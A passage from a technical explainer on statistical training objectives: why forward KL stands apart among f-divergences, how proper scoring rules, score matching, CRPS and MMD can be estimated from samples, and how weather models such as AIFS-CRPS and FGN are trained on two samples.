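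Let p = sq and let q shrink towards zero. The ratio (1 − p)/(1 − q) approaches 1, so h′(sq) − h′(q) approaches f′(s) − f′(1). Going from q to 4q is the same as going from q to 2q and then from 2q to 4q, and each doubling contributes the same amount in the limit, so f′(4) − f′(1) must be twice f′(2) − f′(1). The same argument works for any two factors, so f′(s) − f′(1) turns multiplication into addition. It is also increasing, so it must be a multiple of log s. Therefore f′ is a multiple of log s plus a constant, and f is a multiple of s log s plus a multiple of s − 1. The s − 1 term averages to zero under q.

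The doubling rule is an easy test to apply by hand:

| Divergence | f′(4) − f′(1) | Twice f′(2) − f′(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Reverse KL | 0.75 | 1 |
| χ²(p‖q) | 6 | 4 |
| χ²(q‖p) | 0.94 | 1.5 |
| H² | 0.5 | 0.59 |

Reverse KL lacks this property only because of the order of its arguments. It is a Bregman divergence with the tangent taken at p, which suits someone who has samples from the model and a formula for p.

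### Losses that use a single probability

The Brier score needs only samples from the data, but it uses the whole forecast. A language model can't list its probability for every possible document, so a loss that needs only q(x) for the sampled document x is far more convenient. Statisticians call such a loss local. With three or more outcomes, the log loss is essentially the only proper local loss.

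To prove this, let the loss be s(q(x)), and suppose a forecaster who reports the true probabilities moves a little probability from B to A. If reporting the true probabilities is optimal, this change can't alter the average loss to first order, so p(A)·s′(p(A)) = p(B)·s′(p(B)). With three outcomes, p(A) and p(B) can vary separately, because C takes up the rest. So u·s′(u) must be the same number for every probability u, and s must be a multiple of log u plus a constant. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives this argument, credits the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, and shows that the result holds without assuming that s is differentiable.

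Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used the same property in a theory of experimental design. Scientists often can't say how useful a result would be, so he proposed that they choose the experiment with the highest expected information. He showed that this is a special case of maximising expected utility, under the reasonable constraint that the utility of a reported distribution depends only on the probability it gave to the truth. Under this constraint, the utility has to be logarithmic.

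Other local losses are lower on average for some wrong forecasts than for the true distribution. For example, with the loss (1 − q(x))², the true distribution in the three-outcome example has an average loss of 0.350, but the forecast (0.556, 0.444, 0) has the lowest possible average, 0.322. A model trained on this loss would stop producing C, although C makes up a tenth of the data. The Brier score corrects this by adding the squares of the probabilities of the other outcomes, so it is not local.

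McCutcheon argues that locality is desirable in itself, not just convenient. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters, Amy and Beatrice, both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of showing six and Beatrice thinks one half. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Beatrice ranks higher because of her forecast for a die that nobody rolled. Their log losses are equal. Shuford, Albert and Massengill saw a drawback in their own result, which is that the log loss has no upper limit, so a student who gave the right answer zero probability would score minus infinity. McCutcheon replies that even an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion gives a loss of only about 40 bits. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log loss is too sensitive to differences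 between very small probabilities, which people can rarely estimate well. McCutcheon answers that this hardly matters on average for a forecast with a few likely outcomes and a rare exception, such as a coin landing on its edge, as long as the forecaster gives the exception a modestly realistic probability.

### The two-outcome exception

With two outcomes, p(B) = 1 − p(A), so the condition for honesty becomes u·s′(u) = (1 − u)·s′(1 − u). Many losses satisfy it, including (1 − q(x))², which is not honest with three outcomes. Harremoës (2017), in *Divergence and Sufficiency for Convex Optimization*, points out that with two outcomes every such divergence is local, because the remaining probability can only go to the one other outcome.

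For a single coin, data samples are enough to minimise even TV. If the data coin lands heads with probability p and the model forecasts q, the TV is |p − q|. The forecast's average squared error, which can be estimated from samples, is (p − q)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the model, so the model with the smallest average squared error also has the smallest TV. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jiao and colleagues, because the Bregman divergence here is the square of TV, not TV itself. The method stops working when a model predicts many coins, because average squared error and average absolute error can rank two models differently.

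With three or more outcomes, squaring an f-divergence other than forward KL, or applying any other increasing function to it, never gives a Bregman divergence. Take p = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and q = (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The ratio p/q is 2 for both of the first two outcomes, so merging them loses no information about whether a sample came from p or q. The merger leaves every f-divergence unchanged, and so any increasing function of one. TV is 0.3 before and after. But Σ(p − q)², which is a Bregman divergence, rises from 0.14 to 0.18. Jiao and colleagues also proved that with three or more outcomes, multiples of forward KL are the only Bregman divergences that never change under mergers and other transformations of this kind.

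### What the theorems leave open

The choice of loss matters less if the model can match the data distribution exactly. Every f-divergence in the table and every strictly proper scoring rule is lowest at q = p, so with unlimited data, minimising forward KL also minimises H². The theorems matter when the model can only approximate the data distribution. The model with the lowest forward KL can then differ from the one with the lowest H², and averages over the data can be used to find only the model with the lowest forward KL.

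The theorems also don't rule out estimating p first. If there are only a few possible outcomes, counting is enough, and Karl Pearson's chi-squared test of 1900 compares observed frequencies with a model's probabilities in this way. With a smoothed density estimate, statisticians can minimise H² on continuous data too. Jana and Basu credit Rudolf Beran with showing in 1977 that this method can withstand outliers and still be as efficient as possible with large samples. Its resistance to outliers seems to come from the weights. A data point that is 10,000 times likelier under p than under the model has a weight of −1 for forward KL but only −0.01 for H². The drawback is that density estimation becomes impractical for images or text.

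Jana and Basu's theorem assumes that the divergence is a single integral. They name a useful exception, the logarithmic density power divergence, which takes the logarithm of an average over the data. Estimating it requires no smoothing, although the logarithm makes estimates from small batches slightly biased. Jana and Basu know of no way to avoid smoothing when the mixed part of the integral has a different form, but they leave the question to future research.

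The theorem about local losses assumes the loss uses only the value of q at x. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) also allows the slope and higher derivatives of q at x, and gives a large class of new proper losses that don't require the normalising constant. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) does the same for discrete outcomes by letting the loss use the probabilities of x's neighbours. These losses still give Bregman divergences, so none of them lets us minimise another f-divergence by averaging a loss over the data.

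A developer can also use samples from the model. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (2008) uses the fact that a convex function equals the highest of its tangent lines at each point. Replacing f with a tangent line at each x gives a lower bound on the f-divergence that combines an average over the data with an average over the model's samples. The bound is exact when the lines touch f at the true likelihood ratios, so the developer has to learn those ratios.

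The remaining assumption is that the loss takes one data point at a time, which makes its average linear in p. A loss that compares two data points averages to Σ p(x)·p(x′)·S(q, x, x′), which is quadratic in p, so the halfway test no longer applies.

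## Would drawing more samples at a time rescue the other divergences?

Using data points in groups works only for χ²(p‖q), and only when the same outcomes recur in the data. For reverse KL, χ²(q‖p), squared Hellinger and total variation, no fixed number of data points gives an unbiased gradient. The proof extends the halfway test from single data points to groups of any size.

### The polynomial test

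Suppose a fraction α of a corpus comes from a source P₁ and the rest from a source P₀. The probability of an outcome x is then (1 − α)·P₀(x) + α·P₁(x), which is linear in α. The probability of drawing a particular sequence of m independent data points is a product of m such terms, so it is a polynomial in α of degree at most m. The average of anything we compute from the m points is a weighted sum of these polynomials, so its degree is also at most m. A quantity that is not such a polynomial in α therefore has no unbiased estimate from m data points, which for m = 1 is the halfway test.

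Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, adapted this argument from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann and applied it to a family of distances that includes total variation and the Wasserstein distance. If q is the equal mixture of P₀ and P₁, the distance from the data to q is |½ − α| times the distance from P₀ to P₁. As α increases, this falls in a straight line to zero at α = ½ and then rises again. No polynomial has such a corner, so no sample size is large enough. The squared distance is a quadratic in α, so two data points can be enough. The maximum mean discrepancy also belongs to this family, and two data points are enough for its square.

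If a coin lands heads with probability θ, the quantities we can estimate without bias from a fixed number of tosses are exactly the polynomials in θ. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring the errors in a classifier's probabilities, gives a short proof and credits the result to Halmos in 1946. The TV between this coin and a fair one is |θ − ½|, which is not a polynomial, so it has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of tosses.

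Training needs the gradient, which is Σ ∇θ q(x)·[f(t) − t·f′(t)]. The developer knows q, so the question is how the bracket depends on p(x), which enters through t = p(x)/q(x):

| Divergence | f(t) − t·f′(t) | Data points needed for an unbiased gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −t | 1 |
| χ²(p‖q) | 1 − t² | 2 |
| Reverse KL | 1 − log t | no fixed number |
| χ²(q‖p) | 2/t − 2 | no fixed number |
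| Squared Hellinger, H² | 1 − √t | no fixed number |
| Total variation, TV | −½ if t > 1, ½ if t < 1 | no fixed number |

*Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (2017) proves that a polynomial of degree d in the probabilities has an unbiased estimate from d samples but, in general, not from fewer. The χ²(p‖q) bracket is a quadratic, so two samples are enough. The functions log t, 1/t and √t and the TV bracket are not polynomials: as p(x) approaches zero, log t and 1/t grow without limit and the graph of √t becomes infinitely steep, while the TV bracket jumps at t = 1.

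Setting the bracket equal to a polynomial of degree m and solving for f gives every f-divergence that passes the test. With three or more possible outcomes, f must be a combination of t log t and powers of t up to tᵐ. If we draw samples in pairs, the only divergences that pass are forward KL, χ²(p‖q) and weighted sums of the two.

### Estimating chi-squared from coincidences

The unknown part of χ²(p‖q) is Σ p²/q, and p(x)² is the probability that two independent data points both equal x. A developer can estimate the sum by drawing pairs of points and recording 1/q(x) when both are x and 0 when they differ. In the three-outcome example, two As or two Bs score 4 and two Cs score 2. The points match 42% of the time, and the average score over all pairs is 0.25 × 4 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.66. Subtracting 1 gives 0.66, the true χ²(p‖q).

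The gradient can be estimated in the same way. A coinciding pair contributes −∇θ log q(x)/q(x), and other pairs contribute nothing. The second point matches the first with probability p(x), so the average weight on ∇θ log q(x) at the first point is −p(x)/q(x), as required.

A batch of N points contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the ten-point sample of four As, three Bs and three Cs contains 45. In 12 of these, both points have the same letter. The resulting estimate of χ²(p‖q) is −0.07, negative like the forward KL estimate from the same sample.

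If q is uniform over k outcomes, Σ p²/q is k times the probability of a coincidence, meaning that two samples from p are the same. Statisticians call the count of coincidences a birthday estimator, because two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues (2014) showed in *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* that the number of samples needed to estimate the coincidence probability to a given relative accuracy grows only as √k. The number needed for a sum with a fractional power, such as Σ p^1.5, grows almost as fast as k. Skórski (2026) proved in *Birthday Estimators Are Uniformly Optimal for Rényi Entropy* that no method can beat counting coincidences by more than a constant factor, at any accuracy or confidence level.

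Coincidences almost never happen in the data that generative models train on. Two independent draws of a continuous quantity, such as a person's exact height, are never equal, so the average score is zero whatever p and q are. Digital images and texts are discrete, so the estimate remains unbiased, but it is useless. If each of the 100 tokens in a text is a free choice between two equally likely words, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, and a developer would need more than a million billion samples to expect one coincidence. Every batch without one would give a gradient of zero, and the first coincidence would have a weight of about 10³⁰ if the model were accurate. Real corpora do contain repeated documents, but many are copies of things like licence notices, and a model trained only on coinciding pairs would learn little else.

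Predicting one thing from another is easier if somebody can supply a second answer for the same input. Two people who independently label the same photograph produce a usable pair whenever they agree, which is far more likely than drawing the same photograph twice. An ordinary corpus doesn't provide a second answer for most long passages, because they appear only once, with a single continuation.

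### Sampling until a match appears

The polynomial test assumes that the developer fixes the number of samples in advance. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, dropped this assumption to solve a problem in cognitive science. Researchers there often have a program that simulates a person's choices but no formula for the probability of a choice. For each choice that a real person made, the method runs the simulator until it produces the same choice. If the first match comes on run K, the estimate of the log-probability is

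−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or zero if K = 1. The term 1/k appears only if the first k runs all miss, which happens with probability (1 − u)ᵏ when the choice has probability u. The sum of (1 − u)ᵏ/k over all k is −log u, so the estimate is unbiased. In three model-fitting problems, it generally gave more accurate parameters than a fixed number of runs with the same average cost.

A developer could use this method on reverse KL by drawing x from the model and then drawing data points until x turns up. In the three-outcome example, this takes about six data points per model sample on average. The waiting time K averages exactly 1/p(x), which gives χ²(q‖p). Using a different series in place of 1 + 1/2 + … gives √p(x), and therefore H². The TV step has no such series. An average wait of 1/p(x) draws is far too long for a 100-token text, and the wait never ends if the model produces something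 that never occurs in the data.

### What bias does to training

Many useful estimates have a bias that shrinks as the sample grows, but during training any bias that varies from model to model distorts the gradient. Bińkowski and colleagues proved this by adding up the gradients of an estimated loss along a path from one model to another. If those gradients are right on average, the total change in the loss is too, so the bias must be the same at both ends of the path. The log loss meets this condition because its bias is the entropy of the data, which is the same for every model.

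Suppose a developer minimises the squared Hellinger divergence H² between q and the frequencies in each batch, which stand in for p. With one data point per batch, the loss is 2 − 2√q(x), and its average is lowest when q is proportional to p². In the three-outcome example, training would settle at (0.595, 0.381, 0.024), which gives C about a quarter of its true probability of 0.1. Batches of ten would lead to (0.523, 0.411, 0.067), and batches of a hundred would give C a probability of 0.098. It is best to estimate p from all the data at once.

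### How many samples a good estimate takes

Even then, plain frequencies need a lot of data. Suppose p and q are both uniform over a million outcomes, and we compute the TV between q and the frequencies in a million data points from p. The true value is 0, but the estimate is about 0.37, because about 37% of the outcomes never appear in the sample. With a hundred million data points, the estimate is still about 0.04.

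*Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that an estimate based on frequencies requires many more samples than there are outcomes, S, to be reliable in the worst case. The best possible estimator requires many more than S/ln S, which is about 72,000 for a million outcomes. The paper's estimator uses an outcome's frequency when it is clearly different from q(x). When the two are close, it replaces |p(x) − q(x)| with a polynomial that has nearly the same values and, by the polynomial test, can be estimated without bias. The only bias left there is the small gap between the polynomial and the true function.

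Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, studied the case where both distributions are known only through samples. The threshold for squared Hellinger is again S/ln S, from each distribution. For KL, no number of samples is enough unless something limits the density ratio. For example, C's probability in the data might be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶⁰. A thousand data points would almost certainly contain no C in either case, but if the model gives C a probability of 0.5, the reverse KL differs by about 62 between the two cases. If q(x)/p(x) never exceeds u, the threshold for data samples is S·u/ln S, which is about 7 million for a million outcomes and a ratio of at most 100.

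These are worst-case figures, and real text is concentrated on a small fraction of the possible sequences. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are S = 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token sequences, so S/ln S is about 10⁴⁸.

With continuous data, samples alone are not enough to estimate TV, however many we draw. For any estimator and any sample size, there are two distributions for which the estimate is wrong by nearly ½ on average, so in the worst case the estimator does hardly better than always answering ½. For example, if we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into a trillion equal cells and let p be uniform over a random half of them, its TV from the uniform distribution on the whole interval is ½. But a thousand samples from p would almost certainly fall in a thousand different cells, just as they would if p were uniform on the whole interval. To rule out such cases, statisticians have to assume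 that p is smooth.

### Smoothing the data

Statisticians usually apply this assumption by smoothing the data with bumps of some width h, a method called kernel density estimation. In *Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimates for Parametric Models*, Beran (1977) minimised H² this way and also derived a statistic for judging whether the chosen family of models fits the data. Beran demonstrated the method by fitting a bell curve to clean and contaminated data.

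Smoothing distorts the density, so even a perfect model doesn't match the smoothed data. Basu and Lindsay solved this in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models* by smoothing the model with the same bumps. If p and q are equal, they stay equal after the same smoothing, so with enough data the method finds the right parameters whatever the width h. But the developer then has to compute the smoothed model, and the width still affects how the method treats outliers.

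If the model isn't smoothed too, the width h matters a lot. *Ensemble Estimation of Information Divergence* (Moon, Sricharan and colleagues, 2016) derives the bias of plugging smoothed densities into a divergence. One part of the bias grows with h, because wide bumps blur the density. Another grows as 1/(N·hᵈ) for N points in d dimensions, because narrow bumps leave too few points near each location. The total is smallest at a width of about N^(−1/(d+1)), and the remaining bias is of the same order. Ignoring constants, a million points give a bias of 0.001 in one dimension, 0.1 in five and 0.28 in ten.

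Moon and colleagues reduced the bias by combining estimates made with several widths. For example, if the bias were proportional to h, doubling the estimate at width h and subtracting the estimate at width 2h would cancel the bias. With weights chosen this way, the typical error falls as 1/√N in any dimension, provided the densities are smooth enough for that dimension. The theory also requires a smooth divergence, which excludes TV because of its corner.

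Krishnamurthy, Kandasamy and colleagues (2014), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Rényi Divergence and Friends*, worked out how smooth the densities must be for accurate estimates of a family of divergences that includes squared Hellinger. Let s be roughly the number of times we can differentiate the densities. In d dimensions, plugging in smoothed densities gives an error of order n^(−s/(2s+d)) from n samples. Much of that error is an average over p or q, so we can estimate it from fresh samples and subtract it. A second correction does the same for part of the remaining error. In ten dimensions with s = 2, halving the error takes 128 times as many samples without correction, about 11 times as many with one correction and about 5 times as many with two.

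No method can achieve an error of order 1/√n for all such densities when s is below d/4. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d/4 is 196, so the density would need about 196 derivatives. If photographs lie close to a lower-dimensional surface in the space of pixel values, as many researchers suspect, their density is far less smooth than that.

Another approach estimates the density ratio from distances. If the nearest data point to x is close and the nearest model sample is far away, p(x) is probably larger than q(x). With equal numbers of data points and model samples, the estimated ratio is the distance to the nearest model sample divided by the distance to the nearest data point, raised to the power d, the dimension of the data. Each ratio is very noisy, but Póczos, Xiong and Schneider (2012) proved in *Nonparametric Divergence Estimation with Applications to Machine Learning on Distributions*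 that averaging over many points, with a correction factor, converges to the true divergence as the number of samples grows. They assume that both densities are continuous and stay above some positive minimum wherever the data occur. The estimate is still biased for any finite sample, and the power d makes high dimensions difficult. In 784 dimensions, moving the nearest model sample 1% farther away multiplies the estimated ratio by about 2,400.

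## Which objectives outside the f-divergences also need only samples?

Several well-known families of objectives outside the f-divergences also need only samples from the data. All of them are proper scoring rules, so they can be estimated by averaging over the data. The choice between them depends mostly on what the model can provide. Some need a normalised density q(x), some need q(x) only up to a constant, and some need only samples from the model. Each of the resulting divergences depends on something that forward KL does not depend on, such as the units of measurement or a chosen distance between outcomes.

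### Models with a normalised density

The quadratic score, or Brier score, carries over to continuous data. Minimising ∫(p − q)² dx is the same as minimising

∫q(x)² dx − (2/N) Σ q(xᵢ).

The integral of q² is the expected value of q(x) when x is sampled from the model, so anyone who can sample the model and evaluate its density can estimate the integral without bias.

The density power divergence, which Basu and colleagues introduced in 1998, connects this objective to maximum likelihood. For a chosen α above zero, the developer minimises

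∫q(x)^(1+α) dx − (1 + 1/α)·(1/N) Σ q(xᵢ)^α.

Setting α = 1 gives the quadratic objective. As α approaches 0, the integral approaches 1 and q^α is close to 1 + α log q, so the objective is close to the average log loss minus 1/α. The 1/α term is the same for every model, so minimising the objective becomes maximum likelihood in the limit.

In the gradient, each data point's usual contribution, −∇θ log q(x), is multiplied by (1 + α)·q(x)^α, and a further average over the model's samples corrects for this weighting. A point where the model's density is very low therefore has little influence. Suppose we fit the centre of a bell curve of width 1 to the measurements −1, 0, 1 and 10. Maximum likelihood puts the centre at the mean, 2.5. With α = 0.1 the centre is at 0.025, and with α = 1 it is almost exactly 0. The calculation is easy because the integral in the objective doesn't change when only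 the curve's location does, as *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (Dawid, Musio and Ventura, 2014) points out.

Because of this resistance to outliers, locating the centre of clean data as accurately as maximum likelihood does takes about 1.3% more data at α = 0.1 and 54% more at α = 1. *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* (Kobayashi, 2025) also covers the logarithmic version of the divergence, which can keep its bias near zero even when a large share of the data are outliers. The paper gives an equivalent form without the logarithm that has the same minimum and uses a plain average over the data.

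For whole texts or images, the weights q(x)^α vary too much to be useful. If one document has a log loss of 250 and another 350, the second has about 1/22,000 of the weight of the first at α = 0.1, so it has almost no effect on training. A developer can avoid this by scoring the parts separately. Dawid and colleagues show that a sum of proper scores for parts of x, each given other parts, is also proper. A language model could therefore be trained on the quadratic score of each next-token prediction, which requires only a sum of squares over the vocabulary. Even then, tokens that the model considers very unlikely would have little influence, so it would learn rare words slowly.

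### Models with an unknown normalising constant

If a network outputs a positive number for every x but nobody can compute the total, the developer can still work with the score, the gradient of log q(x) with respect to x. Dividing q by a constant subtracts a constant from log q, and the gradient of a constant is zero. In 2005 Aapo Hyvärinen proposed making the model's score match that of the data by minimising

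½ ∫p(x)·|∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x)|² dx.

This seems to need the score of the data. But when we expand the square, ∇log p appears in only one term that depends on the model, −∫p·∇log p·∇log q dx. Since p·∇log p = ∇p, integration by parts turns this term into ∫p·Δlog q dx, where Δ adds up the second derivatives in each dimension. The objective is then an average over the data:

(1/N) Σ [Δlog q(xᵢ) + ½|∇log q(xᵢ)|²].

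The derivation requires the densities to be smooth and the boundary terms to vanish.

Parry and colleagues give an example in which score matching is much easier than maximum likelihood. Measurements follow a bell curve of width 1 centred at θ, but an instrument records a value x with probability k(x). The normalising constant is then an integral that depends on θ, and maximum likelihood usually has no explicit solution. Score matching estimates θ explicitly, as the average over the recorded values of x minus the slope of log k(x). For example, if k(x) = exp(−x²/2), the slope is −x, so the estimate is twice the average recorded value. This is correct because the recorded values follow a bell curve centred at θ/2.

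Score matching barely detects errors in the relative size of widely separated clusters. Suppose 90% of the data come from a normal distribution with mean −10 and standard deviation 1, and 10% from one with mean 10 and the same standard deviation, while the model splits them equally. The forward KL is 0.37, but Hyvärinen's divergence, which score matching minimises, is below 10⁻²⁰. Near either cluster, the score depends almost entirely on that cluster's shape, so the scores of the data and the model differ noticeably only near zero, where there are almost no data. In practice, no amount of data would reveal the error.

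The second derivatives are also expensive for a large network, because each dimension typically needs its own pass through the network. Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent connected to Hyvärinen's method in 2011, removes them. The developer adds random noise of width σ to a data point x to get x̃, and trains a network s to minimise

|s(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²|².

The target, (x − x̃)/σ², points from the noisy value x̃ back to the clean value x. A network trained on squared error learns the average target for each x̃. That average is the score of the noisy data, because the density at x̃ is an average of bell curves centred on the data points, and the gradient of each curve is its height times (x − x̃)/σ². Dividing the total gradient by the density gives the average of (x − x̃)/σ² over the clean points that could have produced x̃, which is the average target.

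For example, let the data be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let σ = 1. A noisy value of 0.5 came from 1 with probability 0.73 and from −1 with probability 0.27. The targets are 0.5 and −1.5, and their average weighted by these probabilities, −0.04, is the score at 0.5.

Diffusion models use this objective at many noise levels. Predicting the noise in an image is the same task as predicting the score, apart from a factor of −σ. Heavy noise also helps when the data form separate clusters, because it makes the clusters overlap, and the score in the overlap depends on their relative sizes.

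Text is discrete, so q(x) has no gradient with respect to x, but related methods exist for discrete data. For black-and-white pixels, the developer can use the model to predict each pixel from all the others. The model's probability for the observed colour is q(x) / (q(x) + q(x′)), where x′ is the same picture with that pixel flipped, so the normalising constant cancels. Scoring these predictions with the log loss gives Besag's pseudo-likelihood of 1975, and scoring them with the Brier score gives Hyvärinen's ratio matching, as Dawid and colleagues explain.

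### Models that can only be sampled

Some models, such as GAN image generators, offer only samples. For a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature, a developer can train one with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are independent samples from the model and y is the observed value,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|.

The first term rewards samples close to the outcome, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other. The resulting divergence is ∫(P(z) − Q(z))² dz, where P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities of a value up to z under the data and the model.

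Two samples are enough for an unbiased estimate:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

This loss is the distance from y to the interval between the two samples. If the samples are 18 and 22 degrees, a true temperature of 25 gives a loss of 3, and a true temperature of 21 gives zero. A model can't lower its average loss by spreading its samples far apart, because the samples are independent and often land on the same side of y. If the temperature is always 20, a model that gives 10 or 30 at random has a loss of 10 when both samples agree, which happens half the time, so its average loss is 5, compared with zero for a model that always gives 20.

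The energy score replaces |X − y| with the distance between two points in any number of dimensions. If that distance is squared, the spread in the first term cancels the spread in the second, leaving the squared error of the model's mean, so any model with the right mean scores as well as the true distribution. Raising the distance to a power below 2 makes the score compare the whole distribution.

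Bińkowski and colleagues explain that the energy distance, the divergence behind the energy score, is a case of squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of how similar two outcomes are, and its square is

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from the data and y and y′ from the model. If k is 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise, this counts coincidences. In the three-outcome example, two data points match 42% of the time, two model samples 37.5%, and a data point and a model sample 27.5%. The squared MMD is 0.42 + 0.375 − 0.55 = 0.245, which equals Σ(p − q)². A smoother kernel also counts near-coincidences, so it still works when no two images are ever identical.

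An unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy takes two samples from the data and two from the model. The term E[k(x, x′)], which compares two data points, doesn't depend on the model, so an unbiased estimate of the training gradient needs only one data point and two model samples. It also needs the gradient of each model sample with respect to the parameters θ, which is available when a network turns random numbers into images. A language model's samples are discrete tokens, which can't be differentiated this way, so training one requires a different and usually noisier gradient estimate.

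### Units, distances and kernels

The table below shows what each objective needs from the model and how converting the data from metres to centimetres affects its divergence.

| Divergence | What the model must provide | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | normalised q(x) | unchanged |
| Quadratic, ∫(p − q)² | normalised q(x) and ∫q² | 100 times smaller |
| Density power | normalised q(x) and ∫q^(1+α) | 100^α times smaller |
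| Score matching | derivatives of log q(x) | 10,000 times smaller |
| CRPS | two samples | 100 times larger |
| Squared MMD | two samples | depends on the kernel |

The hundredfold fall in ∫(p − q)² happens because, unlike KL, it changes when outcomes are split into finer ones. Suppose we record heights to the nearest centimetre instead of the nearest metre, and both p and q are spread evenly within each metre. Each outcome splits into 100, but the extra detail gives no information about whether a height came from p or q. A difference of d in one outcome becomes 100 differences of d/100, whose squares add up to d²/100. KL stays the same because every ratio p/q does. Among Bregman divergences, only multiples of forward KL always stay the same when outcomes are split like this or merged back.

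Multiplying a divergence by 100 doesn't change which model is best, but transforming the data can. If an economist records the logarithm of income instead of income, ∫(p − q)² dx becomes ∫(p − q)²·x dx, where x is income and p and q are still densities of income. An error in the density at an income of 100,000 then counts ten times as much as the same error at 10,000, so a different model may be best.

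In MMD, the kernel's width sets the distance over which samples count as similar. Under a bell-shaped kernel of width 1, two people whose heights differ by 0.1 metres have a similarity of 0.995. If the heights are in centimetres, the same kernel gives about 10⁻²², and training gets almost no signal from nearby samples. Bińkowski and colleagues prefer a kernel that falls more slowly with distance. One such kernel, 1/(1 + r²/2) at distance r, gives 0.02 in centimetres.

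Units matter more when a loss adds up errors in several quantities, because there is no natural way to weigh an error of one degree against an error of one pascal. The loss for a weather model needs a weight for every variable.

### Training weather models on two samples

Weather forecasters often produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. Early machine-learned models minimised squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, the average is a weak storm in both places. Training with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this averaging and needs only one outcome for each starting state, which is all the historical record contains.

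*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It has 229 million parameters and predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses its own output as the next input. During training, the version with a resolution of about 30 km runs twice from the same starting state with different random noise, and the loss compares both results with the recorded weather at each point. The team found that if one sample exactly equals the true value, the other can be anywhere without increasing the unbiased estimate of the loss. Low-precision arithmetic makes exact matches more likely. The team therefore gave a 5% weight to the ordinary CRPS formula, which treats the two samples as the whole forecast and slightly favours less spread. When one sample matches the true value, the loss is then 1.25% of the other sample's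 distance from it.

The researchers compared the model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts from February to September 2024, using 50 forecasts from each. The new model's scores were 5–20% better for most upper-air variables, but sometimes worse at altitudes where the pressure is 100 hectopascals or less. The team believes the worse scores arose because the loss weighted upper-air variables in proportion to pressure, so a level at 50 hectopascals counted a twentieth as much as one at 1,000. ECMWF began running the model operationally on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts at a time (ECMWF, 2025). Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that it was more accurate in tests than diffusion-based models and needs only one network run per forecast step, whereas diffusion needs many.

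Google DeepMind's FGN also trains on two samples, using the unbiased estimate. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compares it with GenCast, the company's earlier diffusion model. FGN's CRPS was better on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and 6.5% better on average. Its predicted cyclone tracks were about as accurate three days ahead as GenCast's were two days ahead. FGN produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one chip, eight times faster than GenCast, although it is larger and takes twice as many time steps.

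These models add up a separate CRPS for each place, and in principle that sum does not measure how places vary together. Suppose it always rains in exactly one of two towns, each equally often. A model that tosses a separate coin for each town gets the best possible average CRPS in both, but a quarter of its forecasts have rain in both towns and a quarter have none. An energy score on the pair would detect the mistake, because its average would be 0.073 higher than for the true distribution if rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0.

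FGN nevertheless predicts joint patterns well. It beat GenCast by 8.7% on CRPS when Alet and colleagues averaged forecasts over regions, which tests how neighbouring places vary together. They think the network's design explains this. All the randomness in an output of 87 million numbers comes from 32 random numbers that affect every location, so the easiest way to get each place right may be to get their relationships right too. This explanation is plausible, but CRPS doesn't guarantee that the relationships will be right. The design may also be slightly too restrictive, since some forecasts show faint honeycomb patterns, mostly in variables with small loss weights.

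*On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) lists several other global models trained with CRPS, including FourCastNet 3 and Huracan, and notes that CRPS training is also used in climate modelling. ECMWF has since changed its own loss to one that scores different spatial scales separately, starting with the model version it put into operation on 12 May 2026. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) found that this loss controlled small-scale variation better without making the forecasts less accurate.

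### Kernels for images

Bińkowski and colleagues note that MMD with a fixed kernel on pixels struggles with complex natural images, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes most of its pixel values but hardly changes what it shows.

Some recent generators use fixed kernels on a better representation of the image. Inductive moment matching (Zhou, Ermon and Song, 2025) uses MMD to make a network's outputs from different noise levels agree in distribution. On ImageNet, it reached a Fréchet inception distance of 1.99 in eight steps. This distance is a standard measure of image quality, and lower is better. Drifting models (Deng and colleagues, 2026) are trained with a kernel that pulls each generated image towards similar real ones and pushes it away from similar generated ones. They reached 1.54 on the same benchmark in one step.

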